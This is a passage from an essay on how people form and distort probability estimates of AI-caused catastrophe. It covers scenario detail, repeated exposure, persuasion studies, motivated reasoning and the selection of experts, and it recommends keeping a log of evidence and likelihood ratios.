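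The 24 risks also overlap. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" (21.5%) and "weapons and cyberattacks" (21.0%). "Competitive dynamics" (16.6%) is mostly a cause of other disasters, because companies or states in a race may release unsafe systems. So adding up the numbers wouldn't show how much unpacking inflated them, and nobody was asked for a total to compare the sum with.

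The numbers may still be too high. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these experts may be especially worried about their own areas. The published figures are also means of between 34 and 163 ratings per risk, which a few very high answers can raise.

The scale may have contributed too. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone with no idea might put 20 points on each level, and the highest average for catastrophe was 21.5. This may be a coincidence, and asking a random half of the experts directly for the chance of catastrophe would have shown whether it was.

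Comparing these results with forecasting tournaments wouldn't measure the inflation, because the tournament estimates that Saeri and colleagues cite (0.01% to 0.35% by 2030) were for events that kill about 800 million people, a far higher threshold than the survey's. The order of the risks is probably more informative than their estimated size, though even the order depended on the question. Overreliance on AI came eighth when all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, but twentieth in the severity ratings by people who knew the subject. The researchers mention salience as a possible reason.

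### Separating the writers from the estimators

If writing a scenario makes it seem more likely to the writer, someone else could estimate its probability. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes permanently dividing the work this way for AI risks. One team would write detailed catastrophe scenarios, and insurance underwriters who hadn't helped write them would estimate how likely and how costly each one was. Decision-makers would then combine the results, and the process would start again with a new scenario.

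Carpenter and colleagues want to correct complacency as well as panic. Their model includes an analyst who doesn't write scenarios and notices an imaginable risk only some of the time:

average underestimate of yearly losses = (1 − π) × λ × ξ

Here π is the chance that the analyst notices the risk, λ is how often it occurs per year and ξ is the average loss when it does. For a $1 trillion disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, an analyst with a 40% chance of noticing it underestimates losses by an average of $600 million a year. As for panic, underwriters who aren't attached to a frightening story could give that story a probability close to zero.

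American terrorism insurance provides a precedent. Officials have given insurers a scenario in which a car bomb spreads radioactive cesium over Atlanta, specifying the street corner and the wind direction. But the officials mainly wanted to know the losses, which are easier to estimate than the likelihood of such an attack, so the precedent doesn't show that underwriters can estimate the likelihood.

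The Istanbul experiment suggests a more serious problem, because the forecasters there gave higher estimates after only reading the Poland scenario, which someone else had written. In one of Carpenter and colleagues' examples, a terrorist spreads an AI-designed nerve agent through the New York subway, and nobody notices the gloves and mask because it is winter. The winter setting makes the story more convincing by removing an objection a reader might have had, but it also makes the story more specific and therefore less likely.

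The mathematical case that underwriters would restrain panic depends on their errors getting smaller as the imagined disaster gets bigger. It isn't obvious why that would be true of extinction, where they have no past claims to learn from. The model also adds up losses across risks, so including another kind of risk can only raise the total. If underwriters slightly overestimate the risk in each story, a productive team of writers will push the total higher every year. Nobody has tested the proposal yet.

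Giving some underwriters the full story of a catastrophe and others only its outcome, such as "a nerve agent attack on the New York subway kills more than 1,000 people by 2030", could show whether detail affects their estimates. The outcome must be at least as likely as the story. If the group with the story gives the higher number, the detail has inflated it, and the decision-makers should use the other group's estimate.

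### Making the parts and the total agree

Someone working alone can do something similar by estimating the total before listing scenarios. Suppose a researcher estimates a 5% chance of extinction by 2100, then assigns 5% to an AI takeover, 4% to an engineered pandemic, 1% to nuclear war and 2% to everything else. The parts add up to 12%.

Some of this is double counting, because an AI that was taking over caused half of the pandemics the researcher had in mind. Counting each extinction only under its initial cause reduces the pandemic figure to 2% and the sum to 10%. The researcher should then list ways of surviving in as much detail as the ways of dying out, such as detecting a virus early or shutting down a dangerous AI, and see whether any of the individual estimates still look too high.

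If a gap remains, the researcher should look for the reason. Having forgotten about engineered pandemics, for example, is a good reason to raise the first total. If the researcher hadn't forgotten anything, the percent scale may have inflated the estimates for the smallest parts, so it helps to redo those as 1 in X. A researcher who can't explain the gap doesn't yet know whether to believe 5% or 10%, and should report both.

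## Telling new evidence from repeated exposure

People who follow the debate about AI risk hear the same few arguments many times, from podcast guests, colleagues and newspaper columns. Hearing them again may make the risk seem more real without adding any evidence, and few people keep track of what changed their minds.

### Counting one argument three times

Suppose a reader puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. A colleague gives them a new argument, and the reader judges that they would be twice as likely to hear an argument this good if the risk were real than if it weren't. The odds become 2 to 19, or 9.5%. Over the next week, a podcast guest and a friend make the same argument. If the reader doubles the odds each time, they end up at 8 to 19, or 30%.

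But all three people got the argument from the same book. Once the book was out, the podcast guest and the friend would have repeated it whether or not the risk was real. The second and third hearings therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the estimate should have stayed at 9.5%.

Sources can also be partly independent. Suppose the friend is a computer scientist who checks arguments before passing them on. She would repeat this one 90% of the time if the risk were real, but only 60% of the time if it weren't, because she would be more likely to find a flaw. Her endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises the odds to 3 to 19, a probability of 13.6%.

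Bayes' rule has another consequence that helps to catch double counting. People can't expect evidence they haven't seen yet to raise their estimate on average, because if they did, they should raise it now:

estimate now = P(evidence appears) × estimate if it appears + P(it doesn't) × estimate if it doesn't

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and is waiting for the answer to a question about AI. The sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance of a yes, which would raise their estimate to 3.37%. A no would lower it to 0.41%. The rise would be larger than the fall but is less likely, so the weighted average, 0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41%, is still about 1%.

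Someone who is sure that every talk and podcast on their list will leave them more worried is breaking this rule. Either they should already be more worried, or something other than evidence will increase their worry.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about the dangers of advanced AI. He spoke for about 13 minutes, talked with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, for 35 minutes, and then took questions. One of Kestin's counterarguments was that language models learn from human writing and so may be better able to understand human values.

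Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report what the audience thought before and after. An anonymous poll asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%. Of about 180 people who came, 89 answered both times and could be matched:

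| Familiarity with the subject | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70% because the middle answer moved up by one range. Someone whose private estimate went from 59% to 61% would be recorded as having moved 20 points. The fall among the experts comes from two people.

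The share of the audience who felt very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%, and people with little familiarity gained the most confidence.

A rise from 50.5% to 56.9% multiplies the odds by about 1.3, and the same ratio would raise a 5% estimate to 6.4%. A change of this size isn't excessive if the audience learned anything important about AI that evening, but it is harder to tell whether learning caused it.

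### Three explanations for the same rise

Learning fits the table well. Newcomers had the most to learn from the talk, while experts had probably heard it all before.

Salience could also explain the result. The audience had just spent an hour thinking about how AI could kill everyone, which would tend to make that outcome seem more likely even if they had learned nothing. Newcomers had probably imagined it less often than the experts had, so the effect on them could have been larger.

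Social pressure is the third possibility. After listening to Soares, people could easily guess which answer he would like, and those without a settled view had less reason to resist giving it. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that anonymity reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it.

The rise in confidence has been taken as a sign that people were updating their beliefs, because those who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. But explaining an event also raises confidence in it, so salience could have produced the same pattern. The poll also asked about familiarity only after the talk. Someone who found the talk eye-opening may have concluded they had known little beforehand, which would exaggerate the difference between newcomers and experts.

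The design can't separate these explanations because Kestin and Soares had no comparison group that attended a different talk, and they describe no later follow-up. One of them was the speaker and had co-written the book, so he had an interest in showing that the event changed minds. They disclose their roles, but a replication by researchers with no stake in the result would be stronger evidence.

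A follow-up would at least have shown how much of the change lasted. In a British experiment in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), people talked to a chatbot that tried to change their minds on a political issue. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. If the Harvard audience was similar, more than half of the rise had disappeared by mid-April. But that wouldn't prove the rise was a distortion, because people also forget good arguments.

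The best way to test whether people are learning from a message is to take the facts out. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs. Of the several changes the researchers made to the conversation, only telling the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument made a credible difference to the result. Keeping the AI's answers short cut the average conversation from 1,226 words to 588 but didn't detectably weaken the effect, and neither did warning people that the AI would try to persuade them.

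In those conversations, at least, the content mattered more than the amount of exposure. Researchers could use the same design to study AI risk by giving one audience Soares's arguments and another an equally frightening hour of material without arguments. If both audiences raised their estimates by the same amount, learning could hardly explain the increase.

### Five headlines, or eight weeks of hints

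News stories usually give people less information than an hour of discussion does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments on the effect of headlines, with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. One group read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, and a control group read none.

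The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. People remained more concerned about immediate harms, such as misinformation and job losses, than about catastrophe.

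A reader can conclude that AI is powerful enough to cause a disaster and still expect someone to prevent it. The original question was how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, which mixes capability with probability. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this and later added a separate question about what would happen within ten years. Its answers are the ones relevant to p(doom), but the main article gives no figure for how the headlines affected those about existential risks.

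The experiments also can't show why the ratings rose. Headlines bring a disaster to mind, but they also give people information, such as the fact that some scientists are worried, and either could have raised the ratings. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also very different from months of coverage.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied a longer period in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, although their subject was an economic policy. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of the policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

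Eight weeks of quiet arguing changed attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation changed them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the quiet arguing produced a change of 1 percentage point and the open conversation a change of 21.

This is some reassurance for people who worry that background chatter is slowly raising their estimates. But the quiet chatbot could make its arguments only when the topic came up, so some users may have seen few of them, whereas people see headlines about AI without asking. Most people have also had rough views on economic policy for years, while many had no opinion on p(doom) until recently.

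The large effect of the open conversation is a reason for caution. A skilled advocate can change people's views a lot in one sitting, and the size of the change doesn't indicate whether the advocate was right. After a persuasive talk, it makes sense to look for the best counterargument before changing an estimate by 20 points.

### Forecasters who hardly moved

The 2022 forecasting tournament gave people far more exposure than any of these experiments did. Its 169 participants had four months and a financial incentive to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

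Karger and colleagues write that this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing the evidence by Bayes' rule, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views and ran little risk of soon being proved wrong. As support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

Some participants offered more mundane reasons in the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the question in the meantime. They also described working with a dozen people, most of them anonymous, who left hasty notes. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

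The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI, this time adding video calls to the written discussions. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, each group could summarize the other's arguments well by the end. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

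The sceptics' odds rose by a factor of 1.2, close to the 1.3 at Harvard, although their change in percentage points was tiny next to Harvard's six. The comparison is crude, because one or two people can shift the median of a group of 11, but it shows that people with very low estimates can take an argument seriously while their estimates barely change in percentage points.

Participants who already knew the arguments had no reason to change their estimates when they heard them again. The two groups also disagreed about what counts as strong evidence. The sceptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps but said real demonstrations of dangerous AI would change their minds. The Hugging Face hack in July 2026 should therefore matter more to them than another book.

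Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. News coverage can therefore be a good reason to worry less if it makes governments more likely to act.

A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the project wrote that if a long argument fails to move smart people with good forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough. That is a fair point against the concerned group, since other people's reactions to an argument are evidence about its quality. But the sceptics' case also failed to persuade the concerned experts, so neither group can assume that its own resistance is good judgment and the other's is stubbornness.

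### Why a familiar claim feels true

People tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first demonstrated it in *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (1977). Students rated plausible statements, some true and some false, on three occasions two weeks apart. Their ratings rose for the statements that came up every time but not for the new ones. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

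Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, found that repetition made false statements seem truer even to people who knew the facts. One of the false statements was that the pleated skirt Scots wear is called a sari.

Many laboratories have reproduced the illusory truth effect, so it is better supported than the claim that people judge things by how easily they can list examples. But Hassan and Barber found in *The Effects of Repetition Frequency on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2021) that the second encounter with a statement increased its perceived truth the most, and later encounters added progressively less. If that holds for AI risk, the fortieth article someone reads on the subject adds little further bias.

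These studies mostly used trivia, and people rated truth rather than giving a probability. People argue about the claim "AI could kill everyone", and they may resist it more strongly the more often they hear it. Repetition is more likely to affect a supporting claim that nobody checks, such as "most AI researchers expect a catastrophe". In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Kestin and Soares used for comparison, the median answer was 5%. A reader who has seen the false claim five times may base an estimate on it without having decided to believe it. Repeating "Experts have always predicted doom and always been wrong" can affect a sceptic in the same way.

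### When everyone repeats everyone else

Repetition can also spread a belief through a whole society. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described this process in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). When some people express a worry, others can recall it more easily and so find it more believable. They then express it too, which makes it more believable to still more people.

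Kuran and Sunstein distinguish two reasons why people join in. Some lack information and assume that so many worried people must know something. They make the same mistake as someone who counts one argument three times, but on a national scale. Others have doubts but keep quiet because they don't want to look callous or foolish, and their silence makes the agreement look stronger than it is. Kuran and Sunstein call activists who understand this process and try to start it "availability entrepreneurs".

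One of its main examples is Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York. In 1978, residents learned that chemicals from an old waste dump were seeping into their homes. Protests and news coverage grew, President Carter declared an emergency, and hundreds of families eventually moved away at public expense. Kuran and Sunstein argued that the alarm was far greater than the evidence of harm justified.

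That verdict is still open to dispute. When New York's health department followed up former residents decades later, it found no overall excess of cancer but more birth defects than expected. The residents also had a sensible reason to leave before the studies were finished, because waiting for proof would have meant living with the chemicals.

True warnings can spread in the same way. In the 1970s, many Americans stopped buying aerosol sprays after chemists warned that the gases in them could destroy the ozone layer. Few shoppers checked the chemistry, but the warning was right. Kuran and Sunstein accept that a cascade can draw attention to a real danger that people had neglected. Reassurance can cascade too, if executives who are privately uneasy about AI keep quiet because nobody else in the meeting seems concerned.

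The reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation in September had many features of a cascade. But the size of the audience didn't change what Coxon and Hubinger knew, so their testimony would deserve the same weight if only a hundred people had read it.

This distinction is hard to apply among experts. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative questions for each group of forecasters was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. They think the main reason is that a trusted peer's change of mind probably reflects surprising new information. Following a peer is sensible if the peer has seen something new. But if ten researchers each raise their estimates because the other nine did, the group becomes more worried without learning anything about AI.

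### Keeping a log

The simplest protection is to write down each change to an estimate when it happens, along with where the information came from and what was new in it. Here is a log for the reader who started at 5%, with one later development added:

| What happened | Original source | What was new | Likelihood ratio | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague explained an argument | A book | The argument | 2 | 9.5% |
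| A podcast guest repeated it | The same book | Nothing | 1 | 9.5% |
| A computer scientist endorsed it | The same book and her own check | She found no flaw | 1.5 | 13.6% |
| Several governments agreed to limit risky AI training | Official announcements | Governments are responding | 0.8 | 11.2% |

The second column matters most. Filling it in often means tracing a claim back through two or three articles to the person who first made it. If that source is already in the log, only an independent check or some new detail can justify changing the estimate again.

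The likelihood ratios are guesses, and someone can choose them to reach the estimate they want. It helps to write down each ratio before calculating the new estimate, and to ask how likely the same news would be if AI were going to turn out fine.

After a few months, the log can also reveal one-sided reading. A log with no ratios below 1 doesn't prove a bias, because evidence sometimes points the same way for a long time. But it is a good reason to spend a week reading the other side, or to look for developments that never made the news.

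Finally, the reader should compare the estimate from the log with the number that feels right. Suppose the log's estimate is 11.2%, but 25% now feels right. To justify the gap, they would need further evidence that is about 2.6 times as likely if the risk is real as if it isn't. They may have forgotten to record such evidence, in which case they should add it to the log. If they can't find any, repetition is a likely explanation for the gap, and they should go back to 11.2%.

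## Checking for motives and for selection

The estimate that feels right to someone may differ from the one they can justify because of repetition, or because they gain something from a high or low number. Each side of the AI debate accuses the other of the second. In experiments, motives sometimes shift people's probability estimates, but usually by only a few percentage points. Who joins a group can also skew its estimates, even if no member has a motive to favor a high or low number.

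### Poisonous apples

In *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability*, Harris (2009) tested whether people judge an outcome more likely just because it is worse. Participants saw an orchard drawn as a grid of 2,236 colored cells, in which each yellow cell was a tree with bad fruit. Some participants read that the bad apples were fatally poisonous and that the farmer's young daughter often picked fruit there. Others read that the bad apples were only sour. Everyone saw the same grids and estimated the chance that the girl would pick a bad apple if she chose at random.

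People who read about poison gave higher estimates. This severity effect appeared in three experiments, and the reported statistics imply gaps of roughly 5, 3 and 3 percentage points. But it disappeared when Harris switched to a story about a plane that had to drop its bomb on either a city or empty fields:

| Story | People analyzed | Comparison | Share of variation between people explained |
|---|---|---|---|
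| Orchard | 73 | Poisonous or sour apples | 9% |
| Orchard, repeated | 100 | Poisonous or sour apples | 4% |
| Orchard, new colors | 227 | Poisonous or sour apples | 2% |
| Bomb | 61 | City or empty fields | 0.1% (not significant) |
| Bomb, with a grid | 110 | City or empty fields | 0.4% (not significant) |
| Orchard, all poisonous | 192 | Farmer can or can't still act | 3% |
| Falling debris | 205 | Town or wasteland | 2% |

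Harris suspected that the effect depends on whether anyone can still do something about the outcome. The farmer could keep his daughter out of the orchard, but nobody could stop the bomb from falling. In the sixth experiment, people gave higher estimates when they read that the farmer was considering an electric fence and wanted their advice than when they read that he had run out of options. In the seventh, severity raised estimates when the air force could still choose another training site, but not when it had no alternative. But the direct test of whether control changed the effect of severity was not significant, so this explanation is plausible but not settled. Five of the seven experiments also appeared in the journal article *Estimating the probability of negative events* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009).

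Control could matter because of the consequences of being wrong. Weber (1994) argued in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights* that people shift their estimates towards the less harmful mistake. Someone who underestimates a "slight chance" of skin cancer may die of it, while someone who overestimates it has a few unnecessary checkups. People who thought they were equally likely to get skin cancer and stomach trouble took "slight chance" to mean a higher probability when it referred to the cancer.

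If the cost of an error grows in proportion to its size, a person keeps the expected cost lowest by choosing a number that has this chance of being high enough:

cost of underestimating ÷ (cost of underestimating + cost of overestimating)

Suppose a researcher thinks the evidence could support any whole number from 1% to 10%, all equally likely. If overestimating and underestimating are equally bad, the best choice is about 5.5%. If each point too low is four times as bad as each point too high, the number should have an 80% chance of being high enough, so the best choice is 8%. The 8% may be sensible for planning, but it exaggerates what the researcher believes, since the evidence is the same in both cases.

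People who work on existential risk usually think someone can still reduce it, so the severity effect could apply to them. We can't tell how much, because Harris's participants answered in steps of five percentage points. The experiments therefore can't show whether severity would raise an estimate from 1% to 2%.

Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, report a later experiment with real money. They asked 200 people on a London campus about a game in which a player draws a counter four times from a bag of six, one of them red, putting it back each time. On average, people put the chance of drawing the red counter at least once at 45.7% when it meant losing £5, and at 37.2% when nothing depended on it. The true chance is 1 − (5/6)⁴, or 51.8%, so the people who considered a loss were closer to the truth. An improved version of the experiment found no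 overall effect of severity. Weber's explanation also doesn't fit the first result well, because no decision seems to have depended on people's estimates in it.

Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, offered a different explanation, that people mistake their own arousal for a sign that the outcome is likely. De Molière and Harris (2016) failed to replicate those results.

### Expecting the worst on purpose

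Some people lower their expectations before a test to protect themselves, a strategy called defensive pessimism. In *Anticipatory and Post Hoc Cushioning Strategies*, Norem and Cantor (1986) screened 1,027 students and selected 35 optimists and 34 defensive pessimists, all with good grades. Before an anagram test, the students predicted how well they would do compared with their peers, on a scale from 1 to 11. The optimists averaged about 7.5 and the pessimists about 6.7, a difference of roughly 0.6 standard deviations. Their actual scores, about 40 and 39, did not differ significantly.

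The pessimists had done well in the past and knew it, so their record doesn't explain their low predictions. Their answers to the screening questionnaire may explain them. The pessimists agreed strongly with a statement about expecting the worst "even though I know I will probably do OK". Someone who agrees with that has two estimates and acts on the lower one. An AI researcher who tells friends "we're all going to die" but writes 10% in a survey may be doing something similar, and the survey answer is the one to check.

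It is less clear that the strategy made failure easier to bear. Norem and Cantor told half of the students, falsely, that they had done badly, and the pessimists were no happier about this than the optimists. The researchers instead saw the benefit in how much control students said they had had over the result. Optimists who were told they had failed reported less control than optimists who were told they had succeeded, while pessimists showed no significant difference.

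Defensive pessimism also varied with the situation. Students who used it for exams often didn't use it in their social lives (the correlation between the two was 0.38). So we can infer little about whether someone's p(doom) is too high from how pessimistic they are about exams or parties.

People also tend to become more pessimistic as they wait for important news, which psychologists call bracing. Sweeny, Carroll and Shepperd write in *Is Optimism Always Best?* that this tends to happen when people expect the news soon and the outcome matters. In a 1998 experiment that Harris describes, Taylor and Shepperd led participants to believe they were being tested for a medical condition. The participants' optimism disappeared when the condition was serious and the results were about to arrive. According to The Psychologist, nine studies by Kate Sweeny and Angelica Falkenstein found that optimists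 brace as much as pessimists do.

*The Causes and Consequences of Drifting Expectations* describes 625 students waiting for exam grades. Their expectations tended to fall during the wait, which briefly softened the effect of bad news but also made the students worse at learning from their results what to expect next time.

Carroll, Sweeny and Shepperd point out in *Forsaking Optimism* that people may lower their expectations in response to new information rather than to protect themselves. *No evidence for short-timescale temporal declines in expectations* reports that expectations did not fall when people waited about 12 seconds for the outcome of a gamble.

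Bracing for bad news probably has little effect on long-range estimates of extinction risk. People don't expect to learn on a particular date whether humanity will survive the century, and extinction would leave nobody to feel disappointed. Bracing is more likely to affect someone at an AI company who is waiting for safety test results due on Friday. If they raise their p(doom) on Thursday night, they should estimate it again the following week.

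### Optimism is harder to find than it looks

Psychologists have written far more about unrealistic optimism than about pessimism. In 1980, Neil Weinstein asked students how likely various events were to happen to them compared with the average student. In studies like this, people usually answer on a scale from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). If a group has no bias, its answers should average zero. For bad events, the average is usually below zero, and researchers took this to mean that people think misfortune is more likely to happen to others.

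Harris and colleagues show that the method can find optimism in people who have none. About 6% of people in the UK get lung cancer. Suppose everyone knew their own future. The 6% who will get it circle +3, and the other 94% circle −1:

0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76

The group looks optimistic even though everyone has answered sensibly. For the answers to balance, the unlucky 6% would have to circle a number near 16, but the scale doesn't go that high. Small samples make this worse because they often include too few of the unlucky minority. People also overestimate how common rare events are, which can make their own risk look low by comparison.

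If these flaws explain the results, people should look pessimistic about rare good events. In the researchers' first study they did, rating such events as less likely to happen to them than to the average person. An event's perceived frequency predicted their answers, but its desirability didn't. In the second study, 95 students looked at a grid and estimated the chance that a hospital would put either them or a student named Sarah in an infected bed. They were no more optimistic about themselves than about Sarah. The data were 6 to 11 times as likely if there was no optimism than if there was some, depending on how many beds were infected. None of the five studies found people more optimistic about themselves than about others.

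The dispute continues, since other researchers have argued that the statistical flaws have minimal influence. This kind of optimism can't apply directly to extinction, because everyone would die and nobody's risk would be below average. But it could apply to companies. If the staff of every AI company think their own systems are less likely than average to cause a disaster, some of them must be wrong.

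Wishful thinking is more relevant, since a person can believe humanity will survive because they want it to. But the evidence that wanting an outcome directly makes it seem more likely is weak. Harris reports that Krizan and Windschitl reviewed the research in 2007 and found little sign of such an effect. In a large test in 1995, Bar-Hillel and Budescu found that people rated good outcomes as more likely than neutral ones in only 30% of about 1,300 judgments. Harris ran four more experiments with good outcomes and found no effect.

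In one experiment that did find an effect, Price (2000) divided people into two groups and asked them for the chance that a member of one would throw a dart closer to the bullseye than a member of the other. People favored their own side. Harris objects that loyalty to a group could explain this without wishful thinking. The objection may be right, but it doesn't help anyone deciding whether to trust an AI company's staff, or a group of safety researchers, about their own side's arguments.

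Laboratory experiments may also miss the main way that motives affect estimates. Harris's participants were given all the evidence, but people who estimate extinction risk choose what to read. Bar-Hillel and Budescu suggested that apparent wishful thinking outside the laboratory can be an "unbiased evaluation of a biased body of evidence". An engineer who reads only about successful safety tests could weigh each one fairly and still greatly underestimate the risk.

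Being depressed is not a good reason to trust one's own pessimism. Depressive realism is the idea that depressed people may judge things more accurately because most people are too optimistic. It goes back to a 1979 study in which depressed students judged their control over events more accurately than other students did. Dev, Moore and colleagues tested the idea again in a preregistered study in 2022 and found no support for it.

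### What each side says about the other

Most claims about the motives of people who assess existential risk are allegations:

| Alleged motive | Effect on the estimate | Who alleges it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and reputation | Raises it | Harford |
| Podcast appearances, book deals and jobs | Raises it | Big Technology |
| Marketing | Raises it | Véliz, in The Irish Times |
| Wealth and bunkers that seem to offer protection | Lowers it | Véliz, in The Irish Times |
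| Fear of looking weird to other academics | Lowers it | Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher |
| Avoiding the duties that would follow | Lowers it | Gowers, about himself |

Gowers's account is the most credible because he was describing his own motive. Critch was at least describing colleagues he had dealt with, and he found them very reluctant to acknowledge the risk as late as 2018. Véliz said only that warnings "might be a marketing strategy, at least in part" for some people, and that executives might overrate their own safety.

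Money is an obvious motive too. An engineer whose shares would lose most of their value if governments stopped AI training has a motive to believe the risk is small. Someone who has spent years building the technology may want to avoid guilt, and most people would find it comforting to think their children are safe. On the other side, a safety organization may raise funds more easily if donors are alarmed, and a researcher whose friends are all worried might lose some of them by becoming less worried. Looking for these influences is reasonable, but an incentive alone doesn't show that it affected anyone's estimate.

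People can also use the same motive to explain opposite answers, and an explanation that fits either answer gives no reason to think the one given is wrong. For example, critics can say that an AI company's employee who puts the risk at 0.1% is protecting their shares, or that an employee who puts it at 10% is advertising how powerful the product is.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people's roles can affect their estimates even when they are honest. Weber describes a 1979 study in which Birnbaum and Stegner told people they were acting for either the buyer or the seller of a used car, then asked for its true value. Both groups were supposed to give the same fair value, but the buyers' agents gave more weight to low valuations and the sellers' agents to high ones. In Weber's illustration, a mechanic values a car at $2,300 and an uncle values it at $1,800. Giving the mechanic's figure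 70% of the weight, because he is more reliable, produces an average of $2,150. The buyer's agent shifts some weight to the lower figure and arrives at $2,025, while the seller's agent arrives at $2,275. An employee at an AI company and one at a safety organization could read the same two reports and reach different estimates for the same reason.

Critch also drew up a list of biases that could lead AI developers to underestimate the danger, choosing ones that he thought had replicated well:

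- **Illusion of control:** people expect to succeed more often than the odds justify, so developers may think they can control a system when they can't.
- **Scope insensitivity:** people's judgments barely respond to orders of magnitude. Critch says this could lead to overestimates or underestimates.
- **Escalation of commitment:** teams keep investing in a failing project, so developers may stick with a powerful design that they can't make safe.
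- **Mere exposure:** people come to like what they see often, so developers may come to trust a system they have worked with for months.
- **Optimism bias:** developers may think their own system is safer than others, or that it could never do enough damage to kill them too.

The list helps correct the assumption that only pessimists are biased, but some entries are stronger than others. The last one depends largely on the kind of comparison that Harris and colleagues criticize. Mere exposure makes people like something more, which is not the same as thinking it safe. Software teams do seem to escalate their commitment to failing projects, but that evidence is about decisions rather than estimates of probability. Critch left out most biases that would raise estimates because he thought overestimates weren't holding AI development back.

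### Who chooses to study extinction

Even if nobody had any of these motives, experts could give higher estimates than other people, because those who worry about a risk are more likely to make a career of studying it. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has long treated existential risk as a priority.

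Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI researchers put the risk at 20% and the other 900 put it at 1%. Half of the worried researchers join an institute that studies the risk, along with 2% of the others. AI companies hire 10% of the worried researchers and half of the others. A survey gets a 17% response rate, the same as a real survey of AI researchers in 2022, and worried people are twice as likely to answer it:

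| Group | Say 20% | Say 1% | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All researchers | 100 | 900 | 2.9% | 1% |
| Risk institute | 50 | 18 | 15% | 20% |
| AI companies | 10 | 450 | 1.4% | 1% |
| Survey respondents | 31 | 139 | 4.5% | 1% |

The institute's average is more than ten times the companies', although nobody has changed their mind or slanted their answer. The survey's average is too high, but its median is right, because getting twice as many answers from a small minority doesn't change the middle answer. Medians therefore partly protect against selection, but they fail when worried people are the majority, as they are at the institute.

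Real AI companies are more complicated. Their safety teams recruit some people because those people are worried, and others join because they think someone will build the technology anyway and want it done carefully. Some employees leave when they become too worried. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the average level of alarm among its remaining staff fell slightly.

A self-selected group's estimates can still be right. If the 100 worried researchers had studied the evidence and the other 900 hadn't, the institute's 15% would be more informative than the overall average of 2.9%. People who think asteroids are dangerous may be more likely to study them, but we still ask astronomers about asteroids. Selection is misleading when people join because of their temperament, their friends or an early guess, and others then treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

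It would help to know what experts thought before they entered the field. Researchers could also compare experts who had attended effective altruism meetups with those who hadn't, although the attendees might know more about the risk as well as worry more. In surveys, researchers could follow up a random sample of people who didn't reply to see whether their estimates are lower.

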